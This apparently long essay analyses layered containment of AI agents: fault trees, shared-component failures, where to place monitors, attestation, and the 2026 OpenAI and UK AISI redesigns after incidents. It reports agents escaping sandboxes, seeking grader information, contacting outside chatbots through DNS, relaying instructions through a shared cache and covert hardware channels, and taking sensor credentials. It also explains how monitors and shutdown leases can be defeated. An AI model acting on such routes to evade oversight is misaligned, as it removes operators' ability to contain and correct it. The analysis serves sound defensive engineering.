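Suppose a kernel exploit takes 100 days of work, a proxy exploit 20 and a way past verification 5. An attacker can send data to a forbidden address by defeating either the kernel alone or both the proxy and verification, so the kernel is one cut set and the other two layers together are another. The attacker chooses the proxy route, which takes 25 days. Doubling the difficulty of the kernel exploit would not slow this attacker, although the fault tree would show an improvement. In *deepy's shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator deepy compares real components in the same way and judges that escaping both gVisor and a hypervisor is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy service.

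Repetition matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 10,000, a single attempt is a minor risk, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to try the same ideas. Anthropic's prompt injection figures may reflect this. A success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt would give 9.5 percent after 100 independent attempts, but the company measured 5 to 6 percent, even though the attacks adapted as they went. The scale of testing still makes rare events likely. When Anthropic first reviewed its cybersecurity tests, it found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in real break-ins, according to the same statement in Willison.

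Agents that share what they find can be far more likely to defeat every layer than agents that work separately. If an escape requires three separate flaws, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of finding any given one, then each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three. If the agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is about 0.1 percent. If they share what they find, each flaw has to be found only once, and the chance that they find all three is about 99.99 percent.

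That calculation is idealized, since it assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw can be found. But it shows why OpenAI's agents became more dangerous once they had a message board. An AND gate in a fault tree protects a system because one party rarely has everything it needs at once, and agents that share what they find remove most of that protection.

### Does correlation still matter?

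Some people think correlation analysis is meaningless against an adversary. One criticism of Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques is that an intelligent opponent can make normally unrelated failures happen together, so knowing how often they coincide by chance doesn't help.

OscarD (2025) makes a milder version of this argument in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*. An attacker can probe every layer and target the weakest point of each, and a sufficiently capable one may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. One highly secure layer would then be worth more than many ordinary ones. Extra layers also interact in ways an attacker can exploit and make the whole system harder to reason about. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers use the Swiss cheese model only to argue for adding another barrier behind a good one, not to justify weak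 barriers. OscarD replied that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

The critics are right that a β estimated from accidental failures doesn't predict how often an attacker will succeed. Their objection to the structural analysis is weaker, because the list of minimal cut sets still shows how many separate things an attacker has to break. That number is one if the layers share a kernel; otherwise the attacker has to find at least two flaws and make them work together, which may be possible but takes more effort. OscarD accepts this point, and thinks uncorrelated layers could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack.

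Low measured overlap between two judges on a fixed set of test cases suggests that an attacker will have to search longer for an action that both approve, but it does not show that the search will fail.

### Objections to the argument

Real breaches often require several flaws, and few known cases fit the literal claim that a single flaw alone can defeat every layer. Most of the cloud breaches were chains, as was the intrusion at Hugging Face, and each extra step is another place where the attacker can fail or a defender can notice. But the steps of a chain do not each defeat a different layer. An attacker who exploits three flaws in one proxy has still compromised only one component, and in the cloud cases, most steps only led to the shared service or key whose compromise caused the damage.

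Another objection is that a layer can be useful without stopping an attack. OscarD points out that it may delay the attacker, raise an alert and use up the attacker's resources. But delay helps only if somebody uses the time, and an attacker who takes over the host can destroy any evidence still stored there. The objection remains strong for slow harms and for records kept elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that agents' misbehavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is a fair reading of 2026 so far, but it covers only the agents that people caught, and more skilled ones could leave fewer traces.

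An agent may break out of its sandbox even if escape is not its goal, because breaking out can be a step toward any goal that the sandbox obstructs. OpenAI's agents broke out, though they seem to have wanted information about their grader more than freedom. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, since agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

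A model's good behavior still reduces risk. When the chances are small, making attempts a hundred times rarer helps as much as making each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed. That benefit can vanish if an outsider gives the model a motive through planted text. The reduction in risk also has to keep pace with the damage a failure could do. Anthropic reports that safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage from a single failure keeps growing. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that access is now routine.

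### Green on whether sandboxing is enough

By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, AI safety researchers mostly saw the incidents of 2026 as a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners saw companies neglecting basic precautions. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, holds a strong version of the second view. He believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with the right hacking tools, and that the escape surprises only people who assume OpenAI's sandboxes were sound.

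Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writes as an outsider to this dispute and mostly assesses other people's arguments. His history of the OpenAI incident contains evidence for both sides. He harshly criticizes the company's security, and points out that when it rebuilt its package service in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. That supports Ptacek. But Green also reports that the escapes continued. In September, OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent using DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact a remote chatbot.

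The September episode counts against the view that one badly placed package service explains everything. DNS is another service that many machines share and that administrators tend to leave open because ordinary work depends on it. The episode and the Trail of Bits test together suggest that reach is a real possibility even for companies more careful than OpenAI was in June. Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position that fits this evidence fairly well: they think known controls would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They also expect extra investment to do more good in control than in alignment, which is nearly the opposite of Cotra's emphasis.

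Green's argument about worms, programs that spread by copying themselves from one machine to the next, raises a problem that better sandboxes would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed the recipients' behavior. He argues that email, Slack or shared documents could carry instructions between different people's personal agents in the same way. OpenAI's alignment researchers have released evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, although Green says nobody has yet seen one in the wild.

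If Green is right, control can spread from agent to agent without any software flaw. The agents share a text channel that they need for their work and that every sandbox correctly permits. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. Sandboxing controls only whether the agent can reach it. Tighter limits on authority would reduce the damage each hijacked agent could do, but they would not stop the instructions from spreading through permitted messages. In the example stack, the signature check and the kernel's rules would allow such a message. Only the filter and the monitor might recognize it, and both rely on the same judge.

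## Separating the layers and testing the separation

One exploit is less likely to defeat a whole stack if the layers run on different components. Nuclear engineers have the longest experience with this kind of separation. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, issued general design criteria that still apply. Several concern keeping safety equipment separate from everything else.

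### Reactor practice

A reactor's control system adjusts power and pressure during ordinary operation. Its protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses a safety limit. Criterion 24 allows the two to share a component, such as a pressure sensor, but only if the protection system would still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence after losing that component. A shared sensor's signal typically reaches the control system through an isolation device, so an electrical fault on the control side cannot travel back to the protection system.

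Criterion 23 requires a protection system to fail into a safe state if it loses power or a connection. Many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the reaction. Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling the reaction, based on different design principles. These are usually the rods and a neutron-absorbing chemical in the water.

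The rules that followed the Browns Ferry fire specify how to physically separate the cables of redundant shutdown systems that run through the same area. A plant can separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. Alternatively, it can leave 20 feet between them with nothing flammable in the gap, if it adds fire detectors and automatic suppression.

Physical separation did not help at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey on February 25, 1983. The protection system correctly signaled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stuck. They were the same model and had received the same poor maintenance. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. The breakers had also failed three days earlier, and nobody had noticed. In 1984 the NRC required plants to install backup equipment for failed shutdowns. The backup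 had to differ in design from the normal shutdown system at every stage from the sensor's output to the final device.

### What carries over to software

Software engineers can borrow criterion 24 almost unchanged. In the example stack, the orchestrator is the control system, because it starts and places the jobs, but it also configures the filter and the monitor. An engineer applying the criterion would remove the orchestrator on paper and check whether the remaining protection was adequate. It would not be, because all four layers depend on the orchestrator. Failing into a safe state and using different equipment for the same job also carry over to software.

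The 20-foot rule doesn't work well for software, because a gap stops a fire but two copies of one kernel have the same flaws however far apart they are. The Salem breakers are a closer analogy than the Browns Ferry cables. Moving a layer to another machine forces an attacker to reach that machine, but if it runs the same software, the same exploit may then work again.

Reactor protection is also simpler than AI monitoring because it compares a few measurements with fixed limits, whereas no gauge measures whether an agent's command is harmful. Some containment rules are nearly as simple, such as one that blocks every connection to an unlisted address, and those are good candidates for the most isolated layer.

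Stopping a reactor or an AI agent does not end the danger. A reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling. After an agent's container stops, the keys it copied still work and the programs it started elsewhere keep running.

A plant also changes slowly enough for regulators to examine its design before it operates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly proposes structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

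### Where to put the monitor

A monitor close to the agent usually receives more detailed information than one farther away, but it is easier for the agent to attack.

| Monitor's location | What it can observe | What can defeat it along with the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the workload | Commands, files and program output in full | The agent, once it has root there |
| On the host | System calls and connections of every container | A flaw in the host's kernel |
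| In the hypervisor | A virtual machine's memory and devices, as raw data | A flaw in the hypervisor |
| On the network | Destinations, timing and volume, but contents only after decryption | A takeover of the gateway, or a route around it |
| In another organization | Whatever records the operator sends | False records, or a login service that both organizations use |

Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum of Stanford University examined this tradeoff in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003). Intrusion detectors of the time ran either on the computer they protected, where an intruder could disable them, or on the network, where they missed most of what happened inside the computer. Their detector, Livewire, ran outside the virtual machine it monitored and read the machine's memory through the hypervisor.

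One of Livewire's checks compared two lists of the processes running in a virtual machine, one requested from the virtual machine itself and one built from its raw memory. Livewire treated any difference as a sign of intrusion, because intruders often install a rootkit, software that removes their programs from the computer's own list. The hypervisor could also suspend the virtual machine if Livewire crashed, so the machine never had to run without supervision.

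Reading memory from outside has a weakness that researchers call the semantic gap. The hypervisor supplies only bytes, so Livewire had to know how the Linux kernel arranges its list of processes to interpret them. An intruder who controls that kernel can rearrange the list and make the interpretation wrong. Garfinkel and Rosenblum also assumed that the hypervisor would be harder to break than an operating system because it is simpler. That assumption is still reasonable, although the KVM flaws of 2026 show that it can fail.

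AI agents can also be monitored at the model, an option Livewire did not have. The model usually runs on different machines from the sandbox, so an agent with root in the sandbox cannot reach a monitor attached to the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a monitor. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators that examine the agent's reasoning and actions. This monitor does not share a kernel with the sandbox. But its detectors depend on the internal workings of the model they monitor, so a change in training could alter both the agent's behavior and the detectors' accuracy at the same time.

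### Credentials, logs, attestation and silence

Moving a monitor achieves little if the same administrator's key still configures everything. A company can give the monitor its own accounts and a separate team, so that a stolen orchestrator credential no longer lets an intruder change the monitor's settings. But the same login service usually still issues both teams' credentials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that in 2023 intruders used one stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to email accounts at 22 organizations. Having separate administrators did not protect those organizations, because Microsoft's email service accepted the key for all of them.

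The State Department discovered that intrusion from detailed access logs that it paid extra to receive. A log is most useful when the intruder cannot edit it, which is the purpose of append-only storage on a machine that the agent's host can write to but not change. Many such logs link their entries with a hash function H, which computes a short fingerprint of any data:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n).

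Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An intruder who controlled the storage could recalculate the whole chain, so somebody else has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. The evidence then no longer depends on the host for safekeeping, but the host still writes the entries, and those written after a takeover may be false, as some tool results in OpenAI's transcripts were. A host that sends its log once a minute also gives an intruder up to a minute to erase unsent entries, which may include a record of the exploit.

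Hardware attestation lets another machine check what software a host has started. As the host boots, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software, including the kernel. The chip signs these fingerprints together with a random number sent by a remote server, so the host can't replay an old answer. The server releases credentials only if the fingerprints match the approved ones. This way, the server doesn't have to rely on the kernel's description of itself.

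Attestation still depends on the chip, its manufacturer's keys and the time since the check. If an agent exploits the kernel an hour after a clean start, the record still shows a clean kernel. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access, so it matters more to a company that distrusts its hosting provider than to one that distrusts its agent. Some processors combine attestation with encrypted memory, which protects a virtual machine from its host. The encryption also prevents a monitor like Livewire from reading the virtual machine's memory, so a company may have to choose between encrypted memory and this kind of monitoring.

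Most monitors stop an agent by sending an order, which may not arrive. In a safer arrangement, which works like the reactor's electromagnets, the monitor repeatedly renews a short permission, often called a lease, and the agent loses network access when the lease runs out. If each lease lasts 60 seconds, the agent stays connected for at most a minute after the monitor crashes. The stop then depends on the firewall that enforces the lease and on that firewall's clock, rather than on the orchestrator or on a message getting through. An attacker who takes over the monitor can still renew the lease indefinitely.

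### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's August 2026 plan assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine, including through unknown flaws. High-risk code from a model has to run inside a virtual machine, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the wider cluster's infrastructure. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. In ChaosDB, the lack of this protection let Wiz's researchers delete the firewall rules.

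The plan also covers indirect routes, like the package service that agents used in July. High-risk workloads are now barred from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except one that supplies cached web pages. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services, and has reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. Its stated aim is that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks, and an engineer can test whether this holds.

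For monitoring, the plan adds sensors on the hosts, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that test the controls. OpenAI was also building a way to end a test automatically if paged staff did not respond.

The redesign had been under way for about a month when, on September 20, an internal model reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The monitor was separate enough from the network restriction to work when that restriction failed, but the automatic shutdown had its own fault. The episode also shows a gap in any rule that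 stops a run only when staff don't respond to an alert, because acknowledging the alert counts as a response even if nobody acts on it.

OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new approach as building an offline world. The company's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). Full isolation is not yet possible, because the tests need some outside connections to run and to allow monitoring. Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

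Before publishing the October post, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, at a cost of hundreds of billions of tokens. Their goals were to reach the internet, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between isolated tasks. They achieved some of each:

- Some agents combined flaws to escape from microVMs and run code on the host.
- DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) describes flaws in almost every remaining service that provided limited internet access.
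- Agents in separate virtual machines exchanged signals through hardware that the machines shared, although most such channels were slow and hard to use.

The agents also found weaknesses in authentication, logging and monitoring services. That finding matters most for common-mode failure, because a separated design adds these services or relies on them more heavily. A company that moves its logs and monitor off the agent's host depends less on the host and more on the logging service.

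OpenAI had told the agents to look for flaws and had given some of them source code and technical documents, so the results probably overstate what an agent busy with another task would find in the same time. But July's agents had attacked a package service for days without being told to look for flaws. OpenAI reports that the agents in these tests found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. If so, containment and monitoring did not fail together, which was the aim of the redesign. But the claim covers only detection, and on September 20 the shutdown had failed even though detection worked.

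The company sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel, and began monitoring for the hidden channels. It expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

### The UK institute's changes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in August. It had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used that access, without needing to escape, to take sustained action against real people. No boundary separated permitted use from harmful use, so preventing harm depended on the agents' judgment and on somebody noticing.

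AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. The first two changes add an execution constraint and a runtime monitor where the institute had relied heavily on the model. The review of test design may matter as much, because agents try to contact real people less often when their tasks give them no reason to, which leaves fewer attempts for the other layers to stop.

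### Testing for independence

A company can begin with a dependency map, a table like the one for the example stack that lists what each layer needs for its input, verdict and enforcement. A useful map also includes indirect dependencies. Even a monitor that runs on its own machine needs a clock service, DNS to find other machines, updates from a supplier and logins for administrators.

Dependency maps record only the dependencies that somebody thought of. Facebook learned this on October 4, 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its data centers from one another. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command. The company's DNS servers then withdrew themselves from the internet, many of the internal tools for diagnosing outages stopped working, and the engineers' separate emergency network was also down. Restoring service took about six hours. Facebook regularly rehearsed large failures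 but had never rehearsed losing the main network that connects its data centers.

Operators can test the separation by deliberately disabling components and recording which layers stop with them. Netflix made the practice famous in 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the company's servers during working hours. Tests of AI containment should use harmless stand-in programs, because disabling a layer around a real agent leaves the agent less contained.

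Switching a component off, however, reveals only some of the layers that depend on it. A layer that keeps working without the proxy may still accept false data from a proxy that an attacker controls. Testers therefore also need to replace each component with a version that responds on time but gives wrong answers, such as a proxy that leaves one connection out of its log, and check whether any layer detects the error.

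Suppose the company with the example stack now separates its layers. Jobs run in microVMs on the original host. The checker moves to its own machine. The proxy and the filter move to a gateway with its own configuration, and a firewall beyond the gateway enforces the list of permitted destinations. The monitor moves to a separate cloud account under a different team. It receives kernel events, gateway logs and firewall records, and it uses fixed rules and a judge from another supplier. It renews a lease at the firewall instead of using an orchestrator token. Both teams still log in through the company's single login service.

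The table shows which layers an attacker could defeat by taking over one component.

| Component taken over | Before separation | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Host's kernel | All four layers | Verification; the file and system-call rules |
| Orchestrator | All four layers | Verification; the file and system-call rules |
| Egress proxy | Network rule, filter, part of the monitor's input | Filter, part of the monitor's input |
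| Filter's LLM judge | Filter and monitor | Filter |
| Login service | All four layers | All four layers |

If an attacker takes control of the host's kernel, verification still fails even though the checker runs elsewhere, because the attacker can run code on the host without requesting a check. The monitor would also stop receiving reliable kernel events, but it would still have the firewall's records and could still close the network.

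The fault-tree figures give a rough estimate of the benefit, with the kernel's probability of failure kept at 0.001, although the microVMs should lower it, and the login service's set at 0.0001. Before separation, either failure defeats the stack, so the total is about 0.0011. Afterward, an attacker who takes over the kernel still has to get past the firewall. If the firewall fails in 5 percent of such cases, that route contributes 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005. Adding the login service and a small term for four separate faults brings the total to about 0.00016, roughly one-seventh of what it was. The login service now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the risk. Separate logins for the two teams would reduce the total to about 0.00006, which a stronger sandbox could not achieve.

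Measurements of the whole stack can then test such estimates. If a stack stops all n independent harmful test cases, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true joint miss rate is below 3/n. Supporting a rate of 0.00016 would therefore take about 19,000 cases without a miss, and supporting the 0.00000625 that four fully independent layers would achieve would take 480,000.

Testing two layers at a time takes far fewer tests than the half million needed for the complete stack. Suppose the filter and the monitor each miss 5 percent of harmful actions. Out of 4,000 test cases, the filter misses about 200, and the testers give those 200 to the monitor. If the layers are independent, the monitor should miss about 10. If it misses 80, the two share blind spots. Yang's measure of equivalent layers summarizes the same kind of result for larger stacks. Because these tests use a fixed set of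 harmful actions, they reveal shared blind spots but not a kernel flaw that nobody has found, so a company also needs to test deliberate failures.

### What separation costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold and many other workloads were waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI describes the cost and the delays to its research as great. A small company would spend less in total but might struggle more, since it may not have enough staff for two separate teams of administrators.

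Fail-safe rules reduce the time an agent can work. If an agent stops whenever its monitor fails to respond, a monitor that responds 99.9 percent of the time will stop it for almost nine hours a year. Requiring responses from two independent monitors nearly doubles the lost time. Accepting a response from either monitor nearly eliminates the lost time if their outages are unrelated, but it also lets an attacker who controls one monitor keep the agent running after the other stops responding. Staff who lose work to false stops will also be tempted to lengthen the lease or switch it off.

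Isolation can also make a test less informative. The UK institute gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. A model tested with a stored copy of the web may appear less dangerous than it is.

Every added gateway, firewall and log server brings its own software, settings and updates, and therefore its own flaws. OpenAI's agents led it to repair projects including gVisor and Kata Containers, which exist to isolate workloads. An extra barrier usually still helps, because an attacker has to break it as well as the old one. But this doesn't apply to a component that an attacker can reach but doesn't have to get through. A logging service that every sandbox can write to gives an attacker another route, much as the package service did.

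This risk is most concentrated in central monitoring. A company installs sensors with high privileges on all its machines and sends the results to one place so that it can compare events across them. That place may also have the power to stop any job. CrowdStrike's faulty file showed how far one mistake in such software can spread. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own sensors. A company can limit the damage by letting sensors send data but not accept commands, updating them in stages, and using separate systems to collect records and stop jobs. Each precaution makes the monitor slower to repair or act, and the separate system for stopping jobs needs its own administrators, credentials and tests.
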